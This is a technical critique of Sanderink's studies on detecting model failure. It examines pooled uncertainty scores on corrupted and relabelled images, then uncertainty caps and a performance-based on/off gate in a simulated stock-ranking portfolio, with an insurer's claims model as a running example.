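The second model worked well on single images. Within a typical batch, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.712, and the correlation was positive in 93 of the 95 batches. Sanderink then averaged the predictions over each batch. Across batches, this average had a rank correlation of 0.926 with the average actual loss and separated broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955.

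Averaging many case-level scores can therefore show that a whole model is failing, at least when the failure comes from visible damage to the inputs. This conclusion doesn't depend on Sanderink's score. A simpler measure of how unusual the images looked did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.961. In a related comparison that judged batches by accuracy rather than loss, Sanderink's pooled score reached 0.982, while ATC, average confidence and five other methods reached 0.998 or 0.999. Independent results from Garg and colleagues and from Li and colleagues also support the conclusion.

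A high AUROC shows that a method puts the batches in nearly the right order, but not that its estimates are accurate. Average confidence had an AUROC of 0.998, although its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 6.1 for ATC. Overestimating accuracy by about the same amount on every batch doesn't change their order, but a gate that closes when the estimated error rate passes 5% could then stay open when the true rate is far higher. The insurer could choose a different limit for the estimate, but it would need examples of bad days with known outcomes to do so.

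The 95 batches also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 10,000 images and each type of corruption appears five times. Sanderink tested only one batch size, and the images within a batch have little in common apart from the corruption, so averaging 10,000 scores removes most of the noise. The experiment therefore can't show how well averaging would work with 100 cases, or with cases that share many causes. Sanderink leaves a test with small batches of independent images to future work.

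### Changing the labels and leaving the images alone

In the second experiment, Sanderink used the clean test images and changed only the labels, applying 95 random permutations. Each permutation presumably renamed whole classes, so that every picture of a cat might be labeled "ship". The network's average loss ranged from 0.458, the same as on the original labels, to 16.260.

The average predicted loss was identical under all 95 permutations, because neither the images nor the second model had changed. Every comparison between a better and a worse set of labels was therefore a tie, which counts as half in the AUROC, so the result was exactly 0.500. The spread of the scores, ATC, average confidence and disagreement between two models also gave 0.500. Only a calculation from the true errors, which uses the labels, separated the sets, with an AUROC of 1.000.

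Sanderink calls this result "mechanically guaranteed". It would have been the same with a different network, a much better error predictor or a million images. It therefore illustrates the theorem without adding evidence for it, and does not show how often labels change in practice while inputs stay the same.

The corruption result, in contrast, could have come out differently, because the network might have stayed confident on foggy images while getting them wrong, as happened with the rotated digits. The AUROC of 0.955 was measured on these corruptions with this network and this error predictor, so it may not hold for others.

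Sanderink describes some of the corruptions in the corruption experiment as "concept shift" because they can alter what an image shows. They also change the pixels, so they are not concept shift in the strict sense. The averages ranked these batches about as well as the others, with rank correlations of 0.931 and 0.904.

### From corrupted images to real change

Corruption is a favourable test for pooled scores. It normally leaves the right answer for each image unchanged but tends to make the image both less familiar and harder to classify, so uncertainty and errors rise together. Relabelling is the opposite extreme, and most real changes are probably in between, altering both the inputs and their relation to the right answers.

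In such cases, a score-only alarm can work by luck. Suppose news of the mould ruling raises mould claims from 50 to 200 a day, while the total stays at 1,000. If the average uncertainty is 0.30 on mould claims and 0.10 on the rest, the overall average rises from 0.11 to 0.14. That rise might set off the alarm, which would then appear to have detected the ruling.

But the model may have been very certain about mould claims, because the old rules made them easy to refuse. If their average uncertainty is 0.05, the overall average falls from 0.0975 to 0.09. The model then looks more reliable than before, although it is wrongly refusing many more valid claims. In both cases, the change in the average depends on how certain the model is about mould claims, not on whether its answers to them are still right.

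The same problem affects Solozobov's mixed changes. The monitor detected them all, but it would probably have done so from the change in the inputs alone. Sanderink similarly warns that pooled scores for stocks may carry "incidental signal" when the inputs happen to move during a failure.

These methods can also fail under real change when the inputs clearly shift. Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, then tested it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy was nearly constant until 1966, dropped sharply, and partly recovered by 1996. ATC, average confidence and the other existing methods missed the drop. A likely cause is that by about 1980, many male students wore their hair much as female students had around 1930, so a feature the network had learned to rely on now led it to the wrong answer. Koebler and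 colleagues' own method captured the drop, probably because hairstyles changed gradually enough for it to follow them.

Even that method improved when it was given some true labels. In tests on simple artificial data, the researchers labelled half of a batch whenever the method's measure of its own uncertainty passed a limit, starting with the cases that contributed most to that uncertainty. This happened in 10 to 15 of 100 steps and reduced the average miss from between 4 and 30 points to between 1 and 3 points.

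The insurer could similarly treat a jump in the average uncertainty score as a reason to have staff recheck a sample of that day's decisions before anyone closes the gate. Staff could not label half a day's claims, but a sample of 100 would reveal a large rise in errors. The insurer would also need to recheck some claims on days when the scores look normal, because a ruling that changes which decisions are correct, but not the claims themselves, would not trigger the extra checks.

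## A stock-trading simulation of limiting the most uncertain positions

The corruption and relabelling experiments used only artificial changes. Sanderink's two 2026 papers test case-level uncertainty scores on real market events, using a model that ranks stocks. The system reduces the positions with the highest uncertainty scores. The papers also test whether the daily average of the scores can show that the whole model is failing. All the trades are simulated on past prices. Sanderink's literature search found no other study that had applied this kind of score to stock rankings.

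### The stocks, the model and the portfolio

The model ranks up to 100 US companies connected with AI, such as chip makers and cloud providers, on 2,277 trading days from February 2016 to February 2025. On a typical day, 83 of them were listed and traded heavily enough to qualify. The model is a set of decision trees that uses measures such as a stock's recent returns, volatility and trading volume to predict how far the stock will beat QQQ, a large fund of mostly technology shares, over the next 20 trading days. Sanderink retrained it every month on earlier data only.

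The portfolio depends only on the order of the stocks, so the main measure of the model's quality is RankIC, the rank correlation on one date between the model's scores and the later returns. Suppose the model ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their returns rank 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 8. For n stocks, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and guessing gives 0 on average. Real stock rankings score far below 0.6, and this model's median RankIC from 2016 to 2023 was 0.091.

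Sanderink used those years to set all the limits and weights, then froze the rules and ran them once on data from January 2024 onwards. In this period, the median RankIC fell to 0.017, below the minimum of 0.04 set in advance. Sanderink acknowledges designing the system with knowledge of the kind of failure that happened in 2024, which makes the test less strict.

The simulated portfolio buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and shorts the ten lowest-ranked, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the first ten rise by 3% on average and the other ten by 1%, this long-short portfolio gains 2% before costs. It also gains 2% if the first ten fall by 5% and the other ten by 7%.

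The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, stated per year. Without a gate or a cap, the portfolio gained an average of 7.2% a month, with a standard deviation of 9.1%. The monthly ratio is therefore 0.79, and multiplying it by √12 gives a yearly ratio of about 2.7.

That result, equivalent to about 87% a year before compounding, is implausibly good for a real fund. One likely reason is that Sanderink drew up the list of AI companies knowing how the industry had developed by 2022 to 2024, then applied it back to 2016, so some companies are on it partly because they later did well. The simulation also leaves out the cost of borrowing stocks. Comparing two rules on the same stocks is safer than relying on either rule's result alone, although hindsight could affect the comparison too.

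### Predicting how wrong each rank will be

Sanderink's uncertainty score adapts a method from *DEUP* (2021) to rankings. The method trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on data the first was not trained on, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. The remainder is supposed to measure the error that comes from gaps in what the first model has learned.

1. Once the 20-day returns are known, express each stock's predicted and actual positions as percentiles and take the difference. A stock predicted at the 90th percentile that ends at the 40th has an error of 0.50.
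2. Train a second model to predict this error from the stock's score and rank, its volatility, recent return and trading volume, and the state of the market. Use only errors from earlier months.
3. Take the 10th percentile of all errors over a 60-day window of matured outcomes. This is the noise floor.
4. Subtract the floor from each stock's predicted error, and replace any negative result with zero.

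With a predicted error of 0.38 and a floor of 0.05, for example, a stock's uncertainty is 0.33.

The floor is the same for every stock on a given day, so subtracting it does not change their order. A cap based on percentiles therefore selects the same stocks whether or not the floor is subtracted. Sanderink confirmed that the cap's results were identical when the floor came from the same day's outcomes, which no real trader could have known.

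This also means the score does not separate stocks with noisy returns from stocks the model knows little about. If these returns were completely unpredictable, all the errors would be noise, but with a floor of about 0.05, the calculation would still label most of the average error of 0.33 as ignorance. Sanderink tried estimating a separate floor for each stock, but for 20-day returns the estimates had almost no relation to the actual errors.

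The score identifies stocks with larger errors. When Sanderink sorted the test-period stocks into fifths by uncertainty, the average error rose steadily from 0.253 in the lowest fifth to 0.427 in the highest. The score was much less reliable for single stocks, with an AUROC of only 0.583 for picking out errors above the median.

### Why the strongest bets look the most uncertain

A stock predicted at the 95th percentile can end up to 95 percentile points lower, while one predicted at the 50th can end at most 50 points away in either direction. The effect on average error is easiest to see if the model is only guessing, so that a stock is equally likely to end anywhere in the ranking. A stock predicted at percentile u, from 0 to 1, then ends lower with probability u, by u/2 on average, and higher with probability 1 − u, by (1 − u)/2 on average. Its expected error is therefore u²/2 + (1 − u)²/2,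 which is 0.25 in the middle of the ranking and about 0.45 at the 95th percentile.

The second model can learn this pattern from rank alone, and rank was the input it relied on most. The table compares Sanderink's test results with the results expected if the ranking were random and the uncertainty score were a stock's distance from the middle of the ranking.

| Fifth of stocks | Average error in the test period, sorted by uncertainty | Expected error from guessing, sorted by distance from the middle |
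|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Third | 0.308 | 0.313 |
| Fourth | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Highest | 0.427 | 0.453 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so the rise from 0.253 to 0.427 is not evidence that the score contains any information beyond how extreme a stock's rank is.

The same arithmetic could also explain a result that Sanderink treats as a strength. The average error in the highest fifth was 1.69 times that in the lowest during the test period, up from 1.51 times in the earlier years. The ranking model got worse in 2024, and errors grow most at the extremes as a ranking approaches guesswork, so the ratio could have risen without any improvement in the error predictor. With pure guessing and sorting by distance, it would be 1.79.

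The model's signal is also strongest at the extreme ranks, where the portfolio takes all its positions. Over 1,865 days, the median rank correlation between uncertainty and the absolute value of the model's score was 0.616. Any rule that reduces positions in proportion to their uncertainty therefore tends to shrink the strongest bets most. Sanderink considers weights proportional to 1/√uncertainty. If a strong bet has an uncertainty of 0.40 and a weaker one 0.20, their weights are 1.58 and 2.24, so the strong bet gets 29% less money.

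A large error in rank does not make a stock a bad investment. A stock predicted to rank at the 95th percentile that ends at the 60th has an error of 0.35, but it still beats most of the others. The error is only 0.05 for a stock predicted at the 50th percentile that ends at the 45th, but the portfolio would not have held it. Sanderink also found that the model's scores were more closely related to returns among the most uncertain stocks.

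The direct evidence that inverse weighting loses money is weaker than the argument that it does. According to Sanderink's first paper, inverse weighting reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.622 to 0.430 with a second ranking model. For the main model, the list of experiments in the second paper gives the correlation of 0.616 as the reason for rejecting inverse weights but includes no trading result.

The problem may be less serious for models that forecast returns instead of ranks, because a large forecast isn't necessarily uncertain. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) compared a standard optimised portfolio of 500 large companies with two versions that left out stocks whose forecasts were too uncertain. The standard portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. The lenient version, which typically left out 39% of the stocks, reached 1.19, and the strict version,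 which left out 71%, reached 1.24.

The largest fall from a peak shrank much more, from 68% to 49% and 27%. But average returns also fell, from 30.4% to 18.9% and 10.7%, so most of the protection came from taking less risk. Leaving out uncertain stocks did not lower the return per unit of risk and may have raised it slightly.

### Does the score add anything to rank?

In a second paper, Sanderink tested whether the error predictor merely repeats the rank. For each day, Sanderink fitted one curve from rank to predicted error and another from rank to actual error, then subtracted each curve from the corresponding errors to leave the part that rank did not explain. The correlation between predicted and actual errors fell only from 0.186 to 0.178, so about 95% of it remained.

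This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each curve could only rise or only fall. The expected error is U-shaped, high at both ends of the ranking and low in the middle. For the guessing pattern above, the best-fitting rising curve is flat up to the 75th percentile and follows the U only after that. Subtracting this curve removes much of the extra error at the top of the ranking but none at the bottom, so some of the 95% could still come from rank.

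Another result suggests the same. Sanderink's version of the score built from the remainders still had a correlation of 0.317 with signal strength, about half the original score's 0.616. A stronger test would compare stocks equally far from the middle, such as those near the 10th and 90th percentiles, to see whether the ones with higher scores also have larger errors.

A stock's distance from the middle of the ranking would be a demanding benchmark for the uncertainty score. If the ranking were pure guesswork, distance would have a rank correlation of 0.25 with the size of the error, while the score's correlation in the test period was 0.192. Sanderink reports that the score easily beat the absolute size of the model's output, which had a correlation of 0.065, but absolute size doesn't measure distance from the middle. If nearly all the outputs on a given day are positive, the lowest-ranked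 stocks have the smallest absolute outputs, although they are as far from the middle as the highest-ranked ones.

The score reflects more than volatility. In the test period, a stock's recent volatility had a correlation of only 0.010 with its ranking error. However, measures of how unusual a stock's inputs were did not improve the error predictions. Sanderink attributes this to the companies being similar, so that their inputs are rarely unfamiliar after years of training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a score based on novelty would perform.

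Even a score that mostly reflects rank can help show how wrong a prediction might be. Suppose an investor wants a limit that 90% of ranking errors will stay under. A single limit for all stocks covered 98% of the errors in the least uncertain third but only 78% in the most uncertain third. When Sanderink scaled the limit by each stock's uncertainty, using only information available at the time, it covered 92% and 88%. The second paper tried eight ways of using uncertainty to adjust the portfolio further, but none produced a clear improvement.

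### What the cap did

The cap cuts a position by 30% if the stock's uncertainty is at or above the 85th percentile of all the stocks ranked that day, and leaves the other positions unchanged. Sanderink tested the cap only together with a system-level gate, which stopped all trading after poor results, so the table compares rules that share the same gate.

| Weights | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Sharpe ratio, five test months | Largest fall, March to July 2024 |
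|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Equal, with a cap | 1.702 | 0.731 | 6.3% |
| Lower for volatile stocks | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Lower for volatile stocks, with the cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |
| Inverse to the uncertainty that signal strength does not explain | 1.987 | 0.953 | 6.0% |

Over the whole period, the cap barely changed the volatility-weighted portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which fell from 1.886 to 1.877. It lowered the equal-weighted portfolio's ratio more. In the test months, the cap raised the ratio sharply for both portfolios, from 0.375 to 0.925 with volatility weights.

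Five months are far too few to rely on, because a yearly Sharpe ratio calculated from five independent months has a standard error of about 1.5. The volatility-weighted portfolios with and without the cap hold the same stocks, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios is less noisy, but Sanderink still concludes that these results do not establish the cap's value.

The smaller fall in 2024 might simply come from holding smaller positions. About 98 stocks were in the ranking that year, so about 15 were over the limit each day. But the portfolio held only 20 stocks, all from the extremes of the ranking, where uncertainty tends to be highest, so the cap could have affected most of its positions. If 13 of 20 equal positions were cut by 30%, total exposure would fall by about 20%, and that alone would reduce a fall of 8.4% to about 6.8%. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen positions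 by 30% would show whether the uncertainty score contributed anything. The falls in the table also come from only three monthly returns.

The results also don't show that a cap is better than continuous weighting. For the last row of the table, Sanderink removed the part of uncertainty related to signal strength, then gave smaller weights to stocks with more of the remaining uncertainty. On all three measures, this rule did slightly better than the volatility-weighted portfolio with the cap, but the difference in the test months is much too small to be meaningful. Sanderink kept the cap because it is easier to interpret and has fixed settings.

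Another continuous method adds a small multiple of uncertainty to each score when choosing which stocks to buy, and subtracts it when choosing which to sell short. Sanderink's tuning gave uncertainty very little influence, and the Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 1.933, compared with 1.928 for the gate and equal weights alone.

The table uses the reconciled results from the second paper because the text and tables of the first disagree. In the first paper's text, the whole-period ratio is 0.884 with the cap and 0.817 without it, which would be an improvement. In its table, the ratio is 1.877 with the cap and 1.886 without it. That table also gives the test period as 14 months, but according to the second paper, only five complete months were available for comparing these rules.

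### Averaging the scores over a day

For the whole-model test, Sanderink defined a bad day as one on which the model's RankIC was negative, and used the average predicted error across all stocks as the alarm. Over 1,865 days from December 2016 to May 2024, the alarm's AUROC was 0.55. The median, 90th percentile and spread of the predicted errors scored between 0.48 and 0.52, and ATC, an estimator that counts low-confidence cases, scored 0.47. On corrupted images, averaging predicted errors had reached an AUROC of 0.955.

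An AUROC of 0.55 might not be better than guessing. The 20-day returns overlap, so the 1,865 days contain only about 93 separate periods. With so few periods, a useless alarm would often reach 0.55 by chance.

The poor result may be partly due to the use of rankings. Every day has one stock at the top, one at the bottom and the rest evenly spaced between them. The part of the predicted error that comes from rank therefore has the same average every day, whether or not the model is working. Averaging the scores removes the differences in rank that made them informative about single stocks.

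The result is therefore weak evidence about pooled uncertainty in general. A score that measured how unfamiliar the inputs were might respond when the market changed, even if this one did not. The result also does not confirm the theorem about score-only detectors, because a badly chosen score can fall below the theorem's limit no matter how much the inputs change.

The one exception to the weak results was the 84 days from January to May 2024, when the average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.750. Sanderink points out that the inputs also changed in these months, so the alarm may have worked by luck, as the insurer's alarm could after the mould ruling.

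Chance is an equally good explanation, because 84 days contain only about four separate 20-day periods. Other alarms that used no outcomes did worse over the same days. Disagreement between two models had an AUROC of 0.64, while average confidence and ATC each scored slightly below 0.5.

Even if the 0.750 is real, it would not have given a trader a usable alarm. It means that worse days within those few months tended to have higher average uncertainty than better ones, but the averages may not have been high compared with earlier years. Sanderink's first paper reports an average uncertainty of 0.259 during the 2024 failure and 0.271 at other times, so an alarm with its limit set on earlier data might never have gone off.

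## A stock-trading simulation of switching the model off after poor results

Averaging the stock model's uncertainty scores gave no usable warning that its rankings had stopped working. Sanderink's trading system therefore has a separate gate for the whole system, based mainly on how well recent rankings turned out. When the gate closes, the simulated portfolio holds cash.

### Turning past results into a yes-or-no rule

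The gate works as follows.

1. Each day, take the RankIC of the ranking made 20 trading days earlier, which is the newest one with complete returns.
2. Average these matured results, halving the weight of each one every 30 trading days.
3. Measure drift. This combines changes in inputs such as volatility and trading volume, changes in the distribution of the model's scores, and how closely the stocks have moved together.
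4. Measure how much the model disagrees with a second ranking model.
5. Express each of the three measures as a number of standard deviations above or below its own average to date. From the figure for past results, subtract 0.3 times the drift and 0.3 times the disagreement.
6. Convert the total, x, into a health score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Then rescale it so that 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.7 becomes 1, and cut off anything outside that range.
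7. Trade if the resulting gate score is at least 0.2.

Suppose past results are 0.2 standard deviations below their average, while drift is 0.5 above its average and disagreement is 0.6 above its own. Then x is −0.2 − 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.53, the health score is 0.37 and the gate score is 0.18, so the portfolio holds cash. Without the two penalties, x would be −0.2 and the gate score would be 0.38, so the portfolio would trade.

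Under steps 6 and 7, the gate closes when the total falls about half a standard deviation below its usual level, because a gate score of 0.2 corresponds to x = −0.49. The gate compares the model's results with its own usual results, so it can close while the model is still doing well. If the totals follow a bell curve, the gate will be closed about a third of the time even if the model never gets any worse.

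Unlike the stock model's gate, the insurer's has a fixed limit of 5% errors. If the insurer's error rate averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, a gate built like the stock model's would close at about 2.2%.

The gate is also slow. If every ranking from a certain day on were worse by the same amount, the average would not move for 20 trading days. After 50 trading days, or about ten weeks, it would have moved by only half that amount. Drift and disagreement have no such delay, but their weights are small.

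Reopening the gate is easier here than it was for the insurer, because every prediction the model makes in shadow operation can be checked against actual stock prices. But the gate reopens with the same delay, so it can miss the first weeks of a recovery.

### Days traded and days skipped

Sanderink calls a day good if the newest matured RankIC is above zero. The table sorts 2,218 days by this label and by whether the gate was open.

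| | Good days | Bad days | All days | Share of good days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 937 | 234 | 1,171 | 80.0% |
| Skipped | 527 | 520 | 1,047 | 50.3% |
| Total | 1,464 | 754 | 2,218 | 66.0% |

With the gate, the portfolio traded on 1,171 days, and 80% of them were good, compared with 66% of all days. A random choice of 1,171 days would have included about 773 good ones, about 164 fewer than the gate selected. The gate also kept the portfolio out of the market on 69% of the bad days.

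In doing so, the switch skipped 47% of all days, and half of those were good. Sanderink's second paper calls the 80% "bad-day precision", which would mean that 80% of the skipped days were bad, but only 49.7% were.

Skipping so many good days could still make sense if the model had little skill overall on the skipped days. In roughly the lowest quarter of the gate-score scale, the average RankIC was −0.011, about the same as guessing, and 51% of the days were bad. Where the scores were highest, the average was 0.153 and 11.5% of the days were bad. By this measure, the gate mostly avoided days when the rankings were worthless rather than badly wrong.

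About 87% of these days also come from the years Sanderink used to choose the 0.2 cut-off, so the table is mostly not a test on new data. A more serious problem is what the label measures.

### What an AUROC of 0.721 means here

The health score separated good days from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.721. For comparison, Sanderink tested the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the US stock market to swing, on the assumption that the model does worse when the index is high. The VIX had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

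But the label for a given day describes the ranking made 20 trading days earlier, and that result is also the newest value in the series that the gate averages. The test therefore compares an average with its own latest value. The two will usually agree because the series changes slowly, with a correlation of about 0.87 between one day's matured RankIC and the next.

Most of that correlation probably comes from the overlap between 20-day returns, which would make consecutive results similar even if the model's skill varied randomly from month to month. If the correlation is multiplied by 0.87 each day, about 6% of it is left after 20 days.

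A trader needs to know whether today's ranking will do well over the next 20 days. The health score predicted this with an AUROC of only 0.523. The 2,218 days provide about as much information as 111 independent days, and with a sample that small, a useless score's AUROC would often differ from 0.5 by 0.06. There is therefore no good evidence that the gate can identify which new rankings will work.

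Sanderink acknowledges this in the second paper, calling the AUROC of 0.721 "a persistence measurement" and explaining that the gate is meant to follow long good and bad spells, not to forecast single days. That aim is reasonable, but such a gate is useful only if the spells last long enough for past results to help predict new ones. The figure of 0.523 suggests that most did not last that long.

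The choice of label also affects how the gate compares with pooled uncertainty scores. On the lagged label, the average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.526, far below the gate's 0.721. On same-day results, its AUROC was 0.55, slightly above the gate's 0.523. This does not affect the theorem on score-only detectors, but it means these stock data do not show that outcomes work where scores fail.

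The evidence against using the VIX is also weaker than it appears. The model's median RankIC was 0.182 on days when the VIX was in the lowest third of its range over the past year, and 0.071 when it was in the highest third. The rank correlation with the results of rankings made that day was −0.115 for the VIX and 0.065 for the gate's moving average. Both correlations could be due to chance, but they are no reason to prefer the moving average when deciding whether to trade on a given day.

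The moving average of past results had an AUROC of 0.715 by itself, compared with 0.721 with the two penalties added. Anyone building a similar gate could leave out the drift measure and the second model and lose very little.

The health score is also a poor estimate of the probability that a day is good. Its average squared error was 0.266, while always predicting 66% would give 0.224. Recalibrating the score on matured results reduced the error to 0.207. This would matter to anyone using the score in a formula for sizing investments, although the recalibrated score still describes the lagged label.

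### Eight market periods

Sanderink also checked the gate over five turbulent periods and three calm ones, and compared it with a rule that closes when the VIX is unusually high. A decision counted as correct if the gate was open and the average RankIC was positive, or closed and the average was zero or negative.

| Period | Average RankIC | Days skipped by the gate | Gate | VIX rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
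| 2018 | 0.088 | 62% | Correct | Correct |
| 2019 | 0.122 | 15% | Correct | Wrong |
| June to December 2020 | 0.062 | 47% | Correct | Correct |
| January to September 2021 | −0.040 | 73% | Wrong | Correct |
| January to June 2022 | −0.024 | 86% | Correct | Correct |
| January to June 2023 | 0.104 | 11% | Correct | Wrong |
| July to December 2023 | 0.034 | 40% | Correct | Wrong |
| March to July 2024 | −0.013 | 76% | Correct | Correct |

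The gate was correct in seven periods and the VIX rule in five. The VIX rule's three mistakes were all false alarms in periods when the model worked. In the first half of 2023, for example, the VIX was on average higher than on 97% of days in the preceding year, yet the model's RankIC averaged 0.104.

The verdict that the gate was open in 2018 is hard to accept. Its average score that year was 0.323, above the cut-off of 0.2, but it was closed on 62% of the days, even though the model did well. In 2021, the gate counts as wrongly open because its average score was 0.210, although it was closed on 73% of the days.

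Sanderink scored the VIX rule differently, by whether it was closed on more than half of the days. Scoring the gate the same way would make 2021 correct and 2018 wrong, so the total would still be seven. The one mistake would be that the gate was closed for most of 2018, a good year. The relative rule may be the cause, since it can close the gate when results fall from excellent to good.

Eight periods are too few to show which rule is better. The rules disagreed in only four of them, and the gate was right in three of those. If each rule were equally likely to be right in those four, a split at least that uneven would occur 10 times out of 16. Sanderink also picked the periods by hand and describes the comparison as mainly qualitative.

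In March 2024, the model's RankIC averaged −0.112, but the health score was normal at 0.495. The gate score fell to 0.122 in April and was close to zero by May. Because of this delay, the portfolio traded through March, one of the worst months for the rankings, and stopped afterwards.

### What the gate cost

The next table compares portfolios with and without the gate. The whole period runs from December 2016 to May 2024, and the test months are its last five.

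| Weights | Gate | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Sharpe ratio, test months | Largest fall, from March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| Equal | Yes | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Lower for volatile stocks | No | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Lower for volatile stocks | Yes | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Lower for volatile stocks, with the cap | Yes | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

Sanderink's chosen system, in the last row, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.877, compared with 2.730 for the simplest portfolio with no gate. Nearly all of this drop comes from the gate, since adding it alone cut the ratio from 2.730 to 1.928 with equal weights and from 2.614 to 1.886 with volatility weights.

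Some loss is inevitable when a profitable portfolio spends half its time in cash, so a gate that closes at random is a useful benchmark. Suppose a gate is open in a share p of months, chosen at random, and the portfolio earns nothing in the others. If s is the monthly Sharpe ratio without a gate, the ratio with it is

s√p / √(1 + (1 − p)s²).

For the equal-weighted portfolio, s is 2.730/√12, or 0.788. For a gate open in a random 53% of months, the formula gives 0.504 monthly, or about 1.74 annualized. The real gate achieved 1.93. With volatility weights, a random gate gives 1.69 and the real one 1.89. A random gate's result would vary by about 0.2 in either direction depending on which months were chosen, so luck could easily produce an advantage as large as the real gate's.

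The gate did little to reduce losses in 2024 either. With equal weights, the largest fall was 7.4% with or without it. With volatility weights, the gate reduced the largest fall by 0.4 percentage points, and the cap reduced it by another 1.7. The gate stayed open in March, so it could not have prevented that month's losses.

But this comparison may make the gate look worse than it is. Sanderink describes it as covering March to July 2024, but its data end in May, so it contains only three monthly returns. A related version of the portfolio kept falling until July, when it was 16.6% below its peak, so the comparison may leave out the months in which holding cash would have helped most. That version had its deepest fall, 21.9%, in 2021, a year for which the comparison gives no drawdown.

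Sanderink also argues that the gate adds most of the value, because two different ranking models performed similarly once it was applied. Their Sharpe ratios were 1.017 and 0.958 with the gate in the test period, and 1.497 and 0.622 without it over the whole period. The difference in periods weakens this comparison. Two portfolios that hold cash on the same days will also tend to have similar results, whether or not those were the right days to hold cash.

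*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) tested ten rules for using a forecast that might point the wrong way. The best rule abstained on about 36% of decisions and did better than rules that permanently reversed the forecast. But none of the ten ended with more money than a portfolio that spread its money equally every day. The researchers examined these rules after they knew the result of their main test, so they treat the comparison as exploratory.

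### Validity and profit

Sanderink defends the gate on the grounds that it tracks whether the model is valid, not whether it is making money. A model whose rankings have stopped working may still profit for a while by luck, and a careful investor would not want to depend on that. On this view, the lower Sharpe ratio is acceptable in exchange for protection against relying on a model that no longer works.

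The argument is sound in principle. If the insurer's model began refusing valid claims, the insurer should close the gate even though its profits would rise at first. The same could apply to the stock model in 2024, when the median RankIC was only 0.017. Without the gate, the portfolio gained an average of 11.4% a month from January 2024 to February 2025, compared with 6.6% in earlier years. It gained 64% in one of those months, but the other 13 still averaged about 7.4%.

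These gains may be luck, or RankIC may be the wrong measure of validity for this portfolio. RankIC covers the order of all the stocks, about 98 in 2024, while the portfolio holds only the ten at each end. Suppose a model ranks ten stocks from 1 to 10 and their returns rank 1, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 10. The model has placed the best and worst stocks correctly and the other eight in reverse order. The RankIC is 1 − 6 × 168/990, or −0.018, so this would count as a bad day. But a portfolio that bought the first stock and shorted the last would have made the largest possible profit.

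A gate for this portfolio could instead average the difference in return between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked stocks. That measure is noisier, because it uses fewer stocks and a single extreme return can dominate it. But it tests the part of the ranking the portfolio uses. Sanderink's results do not show which of the two measures would have worked better.

If the gate is defended as a way to trade only when the rankings are valid, the rankings made while it is open should turn out better than those made while it is closed. The AUROC of 0.523 on same-day results is little evidence of this.

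The way Sanderink judged success is another difficulty. The study set a minimum Sharpe ratio of 1.5 for the test period in advance, but only for the portfolio without a gate. The chosen system, at 0.925, would have failed that minimum. Sanderink instead judges it by the gate's accuracy and the eight market periods, the evidence that the lagged label and the small number of periods weaken most.

The defence is stronger for a fund that runs several models. When one model's gate closes, the fund could move the money to a model that is still working, and would lose much less by being out of the market. Sanderink designed the gate with this use in mind, but both papers test it on a single strategy that moves to cash when the gate closes.

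### Switching gradually

The system could instead invest in proportion to the gate score, so a score of 0.3 would mean investing 30% of the usual amount. Under the binary rule, the system invests nothing at a score of 0.19 and the full amount at 0.21, so a tiny change in the evidence can move the whole portfolio into or out of the market.

Sanderink tested the gradual version and rejected it. It reduced the largest fall in 2024 by roughly 60%, but its Sharpe ratio in the test period was −0.34, compared with 0.925 for the chosen system. Sanderink's explanation is that the portfolio was still scaled down when the market recovered, so it took part of the losses and missed much of the rebound.

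The 0.925 also reflects volatility weights and the cap, so the two figures are not directly comparable. With the binary gate and equal weights, the ratio was −0.322, almost the same as for the gradual version, so the difference may come from the weights rather than from how the gate switches. Both figures also cover a very short and unusual market period.

The first paper also tested a rule that multiplied every stock's score by a number reflecting the model's recent results. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the system bought and sold exactly the same stocks. The first paper presented as a second piece of evidence its finding that this rule performed no better than the binary gate with equal weights, but the second paper acknowledges that the two results had to match.

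The choice between binary and gradual switching is therefore still open. A gradual gate suits investments, where the amount can vary, and it limits the harm from a wrong decision. A binary gate is easier to audit and requires someone to choose a fallback. For the insurer, a gradual gate would let the model decide, say, 30% of its usual claims, and the rest would still need a fallback.

### An earlier alarm from five-day returns

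The gate's main weakness is its delay. Sanderink first tried to shorten it by relying more on drift, which is visible immediately. Combining drift with past results saved a median of zero days at the same false-alarm rate. Raising an alarm when either signal was bad increased the false-alarm rate from 11.2% to 18.0%.

The second way worked better. It ran a CUSUM on provisional RankICs, calculated from the first five days of each 20-day return. If daily returns are independent, a stock's return over the first 5 days has a correlation of √(5/20) = 0.5 with its return over all 20, so the early result is informative but noisy. Sanderink smoothed these results before running the CUSUM.

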